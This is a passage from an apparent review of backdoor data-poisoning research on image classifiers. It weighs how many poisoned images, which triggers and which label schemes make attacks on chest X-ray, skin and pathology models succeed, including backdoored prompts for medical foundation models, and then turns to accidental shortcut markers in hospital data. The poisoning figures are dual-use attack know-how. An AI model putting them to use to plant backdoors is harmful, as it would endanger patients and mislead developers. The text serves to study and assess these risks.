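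The best trigger position depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 and the digits, small squares worked better in the corners of the image than in the middle, but on TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, most attacks worked only in the middle. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because the objects in TinyImageNet are often off-centre. Testing only one corner on one dataset could therefore be misleading about whether a few hundred poisoned images are enough.

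The researchers also tested two triggers that cover the whole image. One slightly warps the picture, and the other adds an almost invisible pattern that differs from image to image. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the warp reached an ASR of at most 59% and the pattern at most 90%, compared with 99% for the visible square patch. At 0.5%, the figures for the warp and the pattern were at most 12% and 50%. An attacker with only 250 CIFAR-10 images would therefore have done much better with the patch.

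The results also depended on the network. VGG, which had the most neurons, was usually the easiest to attack. AlexNet had an attack success rate of nearly 0% when the researchers froze it as they did the other networks, and it learned the backdoor only after they unfroze more layers. They conclude that backdoors are easier to insert when a developer trains a network from scratch. That is plausible for a visible patch with false labels, but their evidence comes from unfreezing parts of one pre-trained network.

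Patch size also matters in attacks on object detectors, which locate things in a picture as well as naming them. *SSL-OTA* (2024) tested two such attacks. For one, a 5 × 5 pixel patch was significantly weaker than a 10 × 10 patch. The paper describes the other attack as insensitive to size, although its ASR still rose from 68% to 85%.

### Four triggers with the same amount of poison

In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared four triggers on CIFAR-10 and on a set of 4,242 flower photographs. Two were black squares, one in a fixed place and one that moved from image to image. The other two covered the whole image: faint stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave, and a pattern based on features that vary little across the photographs. All the poisoned images had false labels.

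The researchers replaced 10% of the target class with poisoned images. Because they had set some images aside, this came to about 300 images in CIFAR-10 (1% of the training set) and fewer than 100 in the flower set. The table gives the average ASR over all target classes.

| Photographs | Network | Fixed square | Moving square | Sine stripes | Low-variance pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 74% | 61% | 90% | 55% |
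| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 74% | 53% | 63% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 43% | 79% | 16% |
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 75% | 64% | 24% | 26% |
| Flowers | NasNet | 65% | 58% | 18% | 6% |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 15% | 14% | 12% |

On CIFAR-10, results with the same 300 images ranged from 6% to 90%. Sine stripes were the best trigger for two of the three networks on that dataset but did poorly on flowers. The low-variance pattern was the weakest in five of the six rows. This is surprising because theory for linear models predicts that a trigger works best in the directions in which clean images vary least. The experiment is not a clean test of that prediction, since Truong and colleagues did not give the four triggers equal strength.

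The researchers also varied the amount of poison, using NasNet with trucks as the target class. Sine stripes needed the least and were already very effective when poisoned images made up 2% of the class, or about 60 images. The moving square needed the most and had only moderate success even at rates they call impractically high. But averaged over all ten target classes at the 10% rate, the fixed square beat the stripes on the same network, 74% to 63%. The best trigger therefore depends partly on which class the attacker targets.

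Attacks also worked better when the poisoned images came from several classes instead of one, in every combination of network and dataset. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and sine stripes, the ASR was 58% when all the poisoned images came from one class and 97% when the same number came from all nine non-target classes. Truong and colleagues suggest that a network learns the trigger better when it appears on many kinds of image that all have the same label. Another possible reason is that they seem to have tested both attacks on all the non-target classes, although the single-class attack had poisoned examples from only one. A classifier that only separates "pneumonia" from "normal" has just one possible source class, so this difference might not arise.

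More opaque triggers generally worked better, and the most effective ones were plainly visible. The developer's training choices, which an attacker who only contributes images can't control, also affected the ASR. For the black square on flowers, the average ASR fell from 82% to 51% with one training penalty that affects how the network groups similar images internally. Further training on a smaller set of clean images reduced every rate in the table to 18% or less.

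### Why correct labels usually cost more

A network is less likely to learn a trigger when the rest of the image already predicts the label. In the one-weight model, using correct labels raised the number of poisoned images required from 30 to about 6,000.

Experiments support the direction of that difference, though not its exact size. Zeng and colleagues found that simply adding an arbitrary trigger to correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs was ineffective unless they marked an extreme share of the target class, such as 70% (about 3,500 images). With false labels, 250 images and a small white square were enough for an ASR of almost 90% on GoogLeNet. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also describes clean-label attacks as needing a higher poisoning rate and still succeeding less often.

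Barni, Kallas and Tondi's *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* (2019) was one of the first studies to poison images without changing their labels. They added a very faint brightness gradient to pictures of one handwritten digit, then tested the gradient on the other digits. With 1,200 poisoned images, or 20% of the target digit, the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 77% depending on which digit they chose. With 2,400 images, it ranged from 69% to 91%. The rate fell quickly when they poisoned fewer than 1,200 images.

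An attacker can partly make up for a faint training trigger by using a stronger one at test time. When Barni and colleagues doubled the strength of the gradient trigger only in the test images, 2,400 poisoned training images gave attack success rates of 86% to 99%. By contrast, training with a strong trigger can leave the network insensitive to a faint one.

They also attacked a traffic sign classifier with about 200 poisoned images, which is within the claimed range of 100 to 500. The ASR was between 26% and 73% at the lowest test strength and between 78% and 93% at the highest. These figures overstate the attack's overall success because they are averages over only the seven of 15 classes that were easiest to attack.

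Barni and colleagues estimate that an attack that keeps the labels correct must poison a share of images ten times as large as one that changes them. They compare the 20% to 40% of one class that they poisoned with the 1% to 4% in an earlier dirty-label study, but they do not say whether the earlier figure is a share of one class or of the whole training set. Their own attack poisoned 2% to 4% of all the digits, so if the earlier percentages also refer to a whole training set, the tenfold difference largely disappears.

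A clean-label attack can poison only images from the target class, so the size of that class limits the number of poisoned images. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that in a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, poisoning a tenth of the target class affects only 0.01% of the dataset. "Normal" is usually a large class in a hospital dataset, so this limit would rarely protect the pneumonia classifier.

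### When 500 poisoned images fail

Schwarzschild and colleagues provide the strongest reason to doubt that a few hundred images are always enough. They tested two published clean-label backdoors under different conditions. They measured success as the share of 100 trials in which a newly trained model misclassified one marked test image, rather than by ASR.

The first attack used 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the top of the claimed range. Each image had small changes throughout and a 3 × 3 pixel patch in one corner. The researchers re-created the attack's original setting, then changed one feature at a time.

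| Condition, with 500 poisoned images | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Original setting | 86% |
| Larger patch (5 × 5 pixels) | 97% |
| Standard ResNet-18 network | 80% |
| Changes to each image limited to half the original size | 10% |
| Different picture in the patch | 2% |
| Normalisation and augmentation during training | 1% |

Normalisation puts brightness values on a common scale, and developers routinely combine it with augmentation. Random crops can remove a patch in the corner, and flips move it to the other side, which may partly explain why the attack stopped working.

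Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a standardised test, training three kinds of network from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with augmentation. They allowed 500 poisoned images, each changed only slightly. The attack succeeded in 0%, 1% and 2% of trials, averaging 1%. The standard error is about 5 points under their cautious rule for rare events, so the true rate could be somewhat higher, but still far below 86%.

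The other backdoor used 800 poisoned images and succeeded in 69% of trials in its original setting. The success rate fell to 18% on a ResNet-18, 11% with augmentation, and 20% when a 3 × 3 patch replaced the original 8 × 8 one. In the standardised test from scratch, with 500 images, the average success rate was under 3%.

Adding more poisoned images did not make either attack effective. When Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a frozen network on 2,500 photographs, the first attack's success rate stayed at 5% or below as they increased the poisoned images from 25 to 250. With 250 poisoned images, a tenth of the training set, it succeeded in 1% of trials. *BackdoorBench*, by contrast, describes it as common sense that a higher poisoning rate leads to a higher attack success rate.

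The experiments that kept the poisoning rate at 1% are harder to interpret. In its original setting, the first attack succeeded in 4% of trials with 200 poisoned images among 20,000, 30% with 300 among 30,000, 68% with 400 among 40,000, and 92% with 500 among 50,000. The rate alone therefore did not determine success. The results might reflect a threshold of a few hundred images, but the larger sets also gave the network more clean examples and more training steps. The second attack's success rate rose from 26% with 5 poisoned images to 55% with 100 and then levelled off. The success rate of an attack on single images, without a trigger, fell from 100% with 5 poisoned images to 26% with 500. When the researchers fine-tuned frozen networks instead, the first attack's success rate stayed between 1% and 5% throughout.

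These results count against the claim that 500 poisoned images are always enough for an attack to succeed, but they don't show that 500 are harmless. Both backdoor attacks kept the correct labels, and the standardised test allowed only faint changes to the poisoned images. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test an obvious patch with false labels, which a network learns much more easily.

### Clean-label attacks with 20 to 50 images

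Later trigger designs need far fewer poisoned samples. Zeng and colleagues fitted the trigger to the target class instead of choosing an arbitrary one. On TinyImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training set gave an attack success rate of 85.81%, compared with at most 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks at the same poisoning rate. In CIFAR-10, that rate would correspond to 25 of the 50,000 training images.

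Several newer studies report comparable gains on CIFAR-10. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reached ASRs of 90% to 93% on three networks by poisoning 1% of the training set. *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024), which aimed to let people check whether a model had trained on their data, poisoned 0.1%. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the fewest poisoned samples, with a fixed, faint pattern over the whole image.

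| Clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images | Share of the target class | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* | 500 | 10% | 90–93% |
| *Hide in Plain Sight*, earlier design | 50 | 1% | 7% |
| *Hide in Plain Sight*, new design | 50 | 1% | 82% |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 0.4% | 96% |

*Hide in Plain Sight* found that its clean-label attack worked better than two dirty-label attacks with the same 50 images. The paper suggests that 50 examples were too few for the network to learn the link between the dirty-label triggers and the false labels. Correct labels make a given trigger harder to learn, but a better trigger can more than make up for that.

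The low counts do not necessarily hold for other datasets. On a 100-class set of larger photographs, Yang and colleagues poisoned 520 images, allowed stronger changes to each pixel, and got an ASR of just over 83%. Their poisoning rate of 0.4% implies a training set of about 130,000 images, 2.6 times the size of CIFAR-10, but they used 26 times as many poisoned images as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. If the classes were equal in size, those 520 images made up about 40% of the target class, compared with 0.4% in CIFAR-10. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of dataset size, and 520 may not be the minimum needed.

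The attacker's choice of which images to mark can also matter. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) compared choosing images at random with choosing images that are hard to classify. At a poisoning rate of 10%, choosing hard images raised the ASR of several clean-label attacks by 20 to 40 percentage points on one network. This rate must be a share of the target class, not of the whole training set, because the study also used a rate of 20% and each class makes up only 10% of CIFAR-10. At 10%, both selection methods therefore used about 500 images.

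Triggers fitted to a class also need testing on an unpoisoned model, because they may fool it without any backdoor. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) includes this test for triggers calculated separately for each test image. These triggers made an unpoisoned model give the target label 41% to 76% of the time, compared with 82% to 97% after 1% poisoning. Poisoning raised this rate by an average of 34 percentage points. The trigger used by Zeng and colleagues might also fool an unpoisoned model, because they designed it to resemble the target class. This is less of a concern for the fixed pattern used by Yang and colleagues, which they chose without reference to any class.

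The figures in the table come from the attacks' own designers. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a success rate of 86% could fall to 1% when the developer added routine steps to training, so the new attacks also need independent tests under the same conditions.

The number of poisoned images needed varies across these designs. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) therefore set a separate poisoning rate for each attack, at the minimum that gave an ASR of about 90%. Many attacks work with 100 to 500 images, but on CIFAR-10, 20 were enough for one clean-label attack, while 500 almost always failed with another. Any report of the number needed also has to specify the trigger, the type of label, the network and the training method.

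## Experiments on medical images

Few experiments on medical images use only 100 to 500 poisoned images. Most researchers poison at least 10% of the training set, which is about 700 to 45,000 images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) is an exception. Tamang planted backdoors to test a detection tool, and the attack is almost exactly the one in the pneumonia example.

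Tamang used PneumoniaMNIST, a public collection with 4,708 training X-rays shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels, and put a white square in one corner of some X-rays that show pneumonia and relabelled them "normal". With 235 poisoned images, five networks had an average ASR of 99.9% and a clean accuracy of 86.2%. Five networks trained without poisoned images had a clean accuracy of 86.6% and labelled only 2.9% of the marked pneumonia X-rays "normal". With 47 poisoned images, the ASR was still 98.9% and clean accuracy did not fall. Training lasted 10 epochs, so each network processed each poisoned image only 10 times.

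Increasing the number of poisoned images to 471 brought the ASR to 100%, but average clean accuracy dropped to 75.6%. One of the five networks scored 46.8%, less than a program would score by answering "pneumonia" every time, and the other four averaged 82.8%. Tamang does not know why the one network did so badly. It may have failed to train properly. Whatever the cause, any developer would notice a classifier that poor.

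The conditions favoured the attacker. The square covered 1.1% of a very small image, and Tamang used no augmentation, so the square stayed in the same corner throughout training. Tamang also used no weight decay, and in the one-weight model the number of poisoned images matters most when there is none. The study is a single-author preprint, and nobody appears to have repeated it on X-rays of normal size.

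Tamang ran the same attack on CIFAR-10 with the same network, patch and number of epochs. Poisoning 500 of the 50,000 photographs gave an ASR of 91.7%. In the X-ray dataset, which was a tenth of the size, poisoning 471 images had given 100%, and poisoning 47, the same 1% share as in CIFAR-10, had given 98.9%. The difference of eight percentage points between 500 photographs and 471 X-rays may not be due to dataset size, because the photographs are also in colour and fall into ten classes instead of two, and either of these could explain it.

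### Studies that poison a tenth of the images or more

Matsuo and Takemoto (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, attacked COVID-Net, an open-source network that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They put a bright square covering about 0.01% of the picture on 698 of 6,978 training images, gave them the target label, and fine-tuned the existing network on the altered training set. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.3% with "normal" or "pneumonia" as the target and 100% with "COVID-19".

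Matsuo and Takemoto drew the 698 poisoned images at random from all three classes, so some already belonged to the target class. When the target was "normal", about 400 of the marked X-rays were correctly labelled and only about 300 had false labels. A network usually learns little about a trigger from correctly labelled images, so the effective number of poisoned images may be closer to the claimed range than 698 is.

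The attack also reduced accuracy on clean images more than most did. The original network was 94.3% accurate, and the three backdoored ones scored between 78.7% and 88.7%. Matsuo and Takemoto report no control network fine-tuned on the same images without the square, so the retraining itself may explain part of the drop. Some of the new errors were unmarked COVID-19 X-rays that the networks classified as pneumonia. These errors were visible because COVID-19 images made up a third of the test set, compared with 3.7% of the training set. A test set with the training set's mix would have hidden much of the loss.

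Matsuo and Takemoto then fine-tuned the backdoored networks on 6,980 other X-rays, all clean, as a hospital might do with a network it had downloaded. They report that the ASR fell to 80.7% for "normal", 60.0% for "pneumonia" and 73.3% for "COVID-19". These figures are probably too high, since they include the 50 test images that already belonged to the target class. If the networks got all 50 right, the trigger still worked on 71, 40 and 60 of the other 100 images.

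Sun and colleagues used backdoors to test explanation methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's answer. With ordinary X-rays, nobody knows for certain which parts those are, but a planted trigger gives a known cause to look for. They poisoned 10% of 14,814 X-rays (about 1,481) and retrained a network that had been pretrained on everyday photographs. All 11 triggers worked. The explanation tests required working triggers, so the researchers had no reason to look for the smallest number of poisoned images that would be enough.

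Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) report the main experiment on skin disease in *FIBA*. Their trigger blends the coarse brightness and colour pattern of an unrelated photograph into the skin image but leaves the skin image's edges and shapes alone, so a person can hardly see it. They used 25,331 skin images with eight diagnoses, trained on two thirds of them at a time, and poisoned 10% of those, or about 1,690 images. The ASR was 99.5%, and clean accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 86.2% for an unpoisoned network.

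They compared this trigger with three others and found almost no difference. A white patch and a blended picture each scored 99.9%, and a slight warping of the image scored 99.4%. The target class hardly mattered either. The choice of trigger had mattered a great deal when Truong and colleagues poisoned about 300 images in CIFAR-10. The most likely reason for the difference is that 1,690 poisoned images were far more than any of the four triggers needed. If so, an attack that works with 50 images and one that needs 1,500 would give similar results in this experiment.

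Feng and colleagues also controlled the training. They fixed the share of poisoned images in every batch, so over 200 epochs they may have marked many more than 1,690 different images. They added a further share of decoys, which carried the pattern of another photograph and kept their correct labels. The decoys reduced the share of test images in which a wrong pattern triggered the backdoor from 83% to 7%.

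The success of attacks on skin image classifiers did not extend to other kinds of medical imaging task. Feng and colleagues also attacked a program that outlines kidney tumours in CT scans, with 30% of the data poisoned. Their own trigger made the program mistake 71% of the tumour area for healthy organ, compared with 59% for the patch and 22% for the warping. In a program that locates artefacts in endoscopy video, with 20% of the data poisoned, no trigger succeeded more than 17% of the time.

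*Birds look like cars* (2025) tested an attack on skin images and bone X-rays, using a network that justifies each answer by comparing parts of the image with typical examples. It reports a success rate of about 85% with four different triggers, each placed in a random corner. That rate counts every changed answer, whatever it changed to, so it is not an attack success rate (ASR) in the usual sense.

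Nwadike and colleagues used by far the largest collection, 112,120 chest X-rays, and also poisoned the largest share, 40% of the training images, or up to about 44,800. Their triggers were black squares, and even the smallest, a single pixel, reached an ASR of 100% in the best epoch. The clean AUROC was then at most 0.82, compared with 0.85 for both the unpoisoned control and a trigger of 3 × 3 pixels.

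The single pixel was much less dependable than its best result implies. The AUROC for marked images against their true diseases reached as high as 0.82, the same as for unmarked images, so even with tens of thousands of poisoned images, the mark barely disturbed the classifier in at least some epochs. Larger squares did better. A 3 × 3 square worked about as well in random positions as in the centre, though at the stricter threshold its ASR in the worst epoch was 90% in random positions and 67% in the centre.

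### Eight images and a frozen network

The smallest poison count comes from a pathology experiment in *BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024). *BAPLe* attacks medical foundation models, which are networks already trained on large collections of medical images and captions. A hospital can adapt such a model to its own task by prompt learning, which leaves the network unchanged and trains only the prompt, a short series of numbers placed before each class name.

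One task was to sort microscope images of tissue into nine classes, with 32 training images per class, or 288 in all. The paper reports poisoning 8 of these, or 2.8%, although its stated rate of 5% would be 14. The attack success rate was 98.7% with one foundation model and 90.4% with another. Across four models and six collections of X-rays and tissue images, it was never below 90%. Accuracy on clean images usually stayed within a few percentage points of the unpoisoned model's, but in one X-ray task it fell from 58.5% to 47.2%.

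In this attack, the attacker runs the training and computes a faint noise pattern and the prompt together, each adjusted to suit the other, so these numbers do not apply to someone who only contributes images. Hanif and colleagues consider a hospital that sends a few labelled images to an outside firm and receives a finished prompt in return. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) also considers an attacker who publishes such a prompt for anyone to download. It reports that a backdoored prompt can also work on a foundation model other than the one it was made for, depending on the dataset and on which model it was made for.

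The comparison runs in *BAPLe* are better evidence of what a contributor could do, because some of them used a fixed patch instead of a computed pattern. On the same nine-class task with the same number of poisoned images, the patch had an ASR of 89% when the researchers fine-tuned the whole first model and 60% when they trained only the prompt. For the second model, the rates were 84% and 15%. The 15% rate is close to no effect, because Hanif and colleagues made each class the target in turn and counted all marked images, and a model without a backdoor averages one in nine, or 11%, by that measure.

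Freezing the network and training only the prompt did not consistently protect the model. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, it lowered the patch's success rate in seven and raised it in five. For one model, it raised the success rate on all three X-ray collections.

Feng and colleagues' frequency trigger did badly in this setting, with ASRs of 37% and 40% on the tissue images when the whole model was fine-tuned. Its ASR was 99.5% on skin images, with about 1,690 of them poisoned. This fits the suspicion that faint triggers need more poisoned images and that the skin experiment had plenty, but the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

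Hanif and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for their own attack. When they raised it from 1% to 3% of the 288 images, or from roughly 3 images to 9, the ASR rose from 59% to 95%. In another series they varied the size of the training set. The ASR was 1% with 18 images, 61% with 72 and 99.9% with 288. If they kept the poisoning rate at 5%, the number of poisoned images grew from 1 to about 14, and the rate alone cannot explain the increase in ASR. But the number of clean images also grew, so the series does not isolate the effect of the number of poisoned images.

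### The studies side by side

The table lists the experiments with a known dataset size and amount of poison, at least approximately. Where a study gives only a poisoning rate, the count is that rate multiplied by the dataset size and is marked "calc.". The clean result for an unpoisoned model is in brackets.

| Study and images | N | m | m/N | Trigger | Labels | ASR | Clean result | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
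| Hanif and colleagues, tissue, 9 classes | 288 | 8 | 2.8% | Patch and computed noise | Dirty | 90–99% | 91–92% (90–91%) | Prompt only, run by the attacker |
| Tamang, chest X-rays, 2 classes | 4,708 | 47 (calc.) | 1% | White square | Dirty | 98.9% | 86.9% (86.6%) | From scratch |
| Tamang, same images | 4,708 | 235 | 5% | White square | Dirty | 99.9% | 86.2% (86.6%) | From scratch |
| Tamang, same images | 4,708 | 471 | 10% | White square | Dirty | 100% | 75.6% (86.6%) | From scratch |
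| Matsuo and Takemoto, chest X-rays, 3 classes | 6,978 | 698 | 10% | Bright square | Dirty, some correct by chance | 99–100% | 79–89% (94.3%) | Fine-tuned |
| Sun and colleagues, chest X-rays, 4 classes | 14,814 | 1,481 (calc.) | 10% | Patches, fixed or computed | Dirty | Above 95% | 93.4% (94.0%) | Fine-tuned |
| Feng and colleagues, skin, 8 classes | 16,900 (calc.) | 1,690 (calc.) | 10% | Frequency pattern | Dirty | 99.5% | 85.4% (86.2%) | Starting weights not stated |
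| Nwadike and colleagues, chest X-rays, 14 labels | Up to 112,120 | Up to 44,800 (calc.) | 40% | Black square | Dirty | Up to 100% | AUROC 0.82–0.85 (0.85) | Starting weights not stated |

Of these studies, only Tamang succeeded with 100 to 500 poisoned images. It did so twice, with 235 and 471, although the second attack lowered clean accuracy. Two attacks succeeded with fewer than 100 images, and the rest used more than 500. The medical evidence therefore supports the modest part of Abtahi's claim, that a few hundred images can be enough, when the attack uses a visible square and false labels and the X-ray dataset is small.

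No study in the table varied the dataset size while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed, so none supports the claim that dataset size makes no difference. The largest dataset in which 500 or fewer poisoned images worked had only 4,708 images, about 1/200 of the million in the claim. The lowest poisoning rate was 1%, whereas 500 poisoned images in a dataset of a million would be 0.05%.

The table also contains no clean-label attack. On everyday photographs, with 500 poisoned images, whether some triggers worked depended on whether the labels were correct. Someone who can add scans to a hospital archive but cannot change the diagnoses would have to use correct labels, and these experiments don't show how many images that would take. They also don't cover retinal scans, another type of image that medical classifiers are commonly used on.

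### How medical images differ from photographs

Medical datasets are often small. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026), which is about a different kind of attack, lists three widely used public collections, one with 4,709 chest X-rays for training, one with 2,930 retinal images and one with 17,732 skin images. Adding 500 poisoned images to each would raise the poisoned share to about 10%, 15% and 3%, respectively. At these rates, most attacks with false labels would be expected to work whether success depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the dataset. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for large datasets, such as those that hospitals create by pooling their archives.

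Dataset size is harder to interpret when a model is fine-tuned. A foundation model may have learned from millions of images before a hospital adapts it with 288 of its own. If 8 of the 288 are poisoned, they are a substantial share of the data in the last stage of training, which sets the prompt, even though they are a tiny share of all the images the model has processed. *BAPLe* therefore doesn't show that 8 poisoned images can outweigh millions of clean ones. To test that, researchers would have to include the 8 images in the first stage. Matsuo and Takemoto's second experiment comes closer to such a test because clean training followed the poisoning, and it weakened the backdoor considerably.

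When a dataset has few classes, some of them rare, poisoned images make up a large part of the target class. Tamang's training set had only 1,214 normal X-rays, so adding 47, 235 or 471 marked images made them 4%, 16% or 28% of everything labelled "normal". The share was even larger when Matsuo and Takemoto chose COVID-19 as the target. Their training set had 258 COVID-19 images before poisoning and 931 images with that label afterwards, about three quarters of which carried the square. Anyone who looked through those images would have seen the square. In a large class, such as "normal" in a pooled hospital archive, the same number of marked images would be much harder to find by eye.

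Chest X-rays are greyscale and framed in much the same way, with the lungs in the middle and dark or plain areas at the corners. In theory this helps the attacker, because a trigger works best where clean images vary least. The experiments do not test this properly. Nwadike and colleagues found that triggers in random positions worked well, but they poisoned 40% of the images, and at that rate a network can learn even a badly placed trigger. Skin photographs vary more in colour and framing, and the patch still succeeded on them 99.9% of the time, but again with far more poisoned images than the small number claimed to be enough.

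When a classifier checks an X-ray for several diseases, a single poisoned image can train it to give more than one wrong answer. Nwadike and colleagues labelled the target disease as present in each poisoned X-ray and the other 13 as absent. A poisoned X-ray from a patient with only two of those other diseases therefore trained the network to give three wrong answers. Most X-rays show few of the 14 diseases, so most of the "absent" labels were correct, but the number of poisoned images still cannot be compared directly with the number for a classifier that gives one answer per image.

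Processing can also weaken a trigger before the network receives it. Medical scans usually have more pixels than a classifier accepts, so developers shrink them. The square in Matsuo and Takemoto's experiment was 5 pixels wide in a 480 × 480 image. If a developer shrank that image to 224 × 224, a common size, the square would still be about 2 pixels wide. At 28 × 28, each new pixel would average about 294 old ones. The square's 25 pixels would make up less than 9% of one new pixel, and the mark would almost disappear. This problem didn't arise in Tamang's experiment because Tamang added the square to images that were already 28 × 28. Such experiments don't measure the risk that shrinking will weaken the trigger when an attacker marks original scans without knowing how the developer will resize them.

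Some brightness adjustments affect a trigger more than others. Sun and colleagues divided every pixel value by 255, which changes the units but preserves the contrast between a patch and its surroundings. Radiology software often does more, and may display only a chosen range of brightness and turn everything above it white. This would hide a pale mark on bone but not a black one. None of the studies in the table compares the same trigger with and without these steps, and Abtahi's range of 100 to 500 images does not account for them either.

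### When the trigger is a characteristic of the patient

In all the attacks so far, the attacker adds the trigger to an image. In Abtahi's radiology scenario, a characteristic of the patient, such as age or sex, has to act as the trigger. This attack would be more dangerous in one way, because the attacker would not need to alter any scan after training. But correctly labelled scans of similar patients would contradict the poisoned ones.

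*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) tested this second kind of attack on a public collection of chest X-rays, with 17 target groups defined by sex, age, or both. Within the chosen group, it changed the labels of 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pneumonia cases to "no finding" without altering the images, and it included an unpoisoned control. The false labels were in both the training and validation data, which assumes a somewhat stronger attacker than one who can alter only the training set.

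This design measures the effect of relabelling a given percentage of a group's cases. It cannot support the claim about a fixed number of poisoned images, because the size of the collection stayed the same and the amount of poison was always a percentage. The groups differ in size, so 5% of the cases among all women is more images than 5% among women over 80. Comparing groups at the same percentage could hint at whether the number or the percentage matters, but older women also differ from younger ones in how their X-rays look and how often they have pneumonia.

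The scenario is far from these conditions. Suppose that the target group makes up 10% of a million X-rays and that 10% of its members have pneumonia. The group then has 10,000 pneumonia X-rays, and 250 false labels affect 2.5% of them, half of the lowest rate in the experiment. A network that recognises the group but cannot tell the relabelled X-rays from the group's other pneumonia X-rays would minimise its loss by giving "normal" a probability of about 2.5% for all of them. That might change the result for a few borderline cases, but it would not make the classifier miss pneumonia in the group as a whole. To relabel half of the group's pneumonia cases, the attacker would need 5,000 images, or 50 in a dataset of 10,000 with the same proportions.

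If ordinary patients share the targeted characteristic, the number of poisoned images an attacker needs should therefore grow with the dataset, and none of the experiments described here gives a reason to expect otherwise. A very small group would be an exception. If only 400 of the million X-rays showed pneumonia in patients from such a group, 250 false labels would cover more than 60% of those 400, and the classifier might well learn to miss the disease in that group. Even developers who tested the group separately might have too few images to be sure whether this had happened.

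## Accidental markers in hospital data and the record of real attacks

Routine hospital work leaves marks on medical images. A technician places a metal letter beside the patient to show left from right, or a surgeon draws on the skin around a mole. If a mark appears more often with one diagnosis than with another, a classifier can lower its loss by using the mark. Researchers call this learned rule a shortcut, and it can look much like a backdoor even though nobody planted it.

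### Metal tokens that identify the hospital

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The largest group was the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection that Nwadike and colleagues later poisoned. Pneumonia was labeled in 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York.

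A network trained on both groups had an AUROC of 0.931 on a pooled test set, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which were not in its training data. A rule that ignored the image and ranked each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate would have scored 0.861 on the pooled set.

Another network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Heat maps showed that it had learned to detect the metal token in the corner of the image, which remained detectable even after the researchers shrank every X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels. But the network did not depend on the token, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

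*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a network may be able to identify the hospital without using this information to diagnose disease. In one example, a researcher removed most of the information about the hospital from a pathology model. The AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUROC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

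Zech and colleagues tested directly whether the network relied on the hospital, using groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 on the Indiana data. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled set and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana data. The groups differed only in how well the hospital predicted the label, so the network must have used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

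A similar problem can arise inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a classifier could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed these differences only when they looked through the images afterwards.

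### Chest drains and surgical ink

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist who reviewed its errors saw that many of the missed cases had no drain. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The overall AUROC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, which are the untreated cases a hospital most needs to find.

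Part of that gap may exist because a lung collapse serious enough to need a drain is probably easier to see. But *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to X-rays with drains even when the patient had no pneumothorax, which is hard to explain unless the networks use the drain.

Newer models still have this problem, to varying degrees. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) examines the drain shortcut in a classifier built on a recent medical foundation model and calls shortcut learning an open problem. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the output of a frozen image–text model. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the older network. The comparison is unreliable because it relied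 on software to identify drains in X-rays without pneumothorax. The researchers checked five images by eye and found that the software had missed a drain in three.

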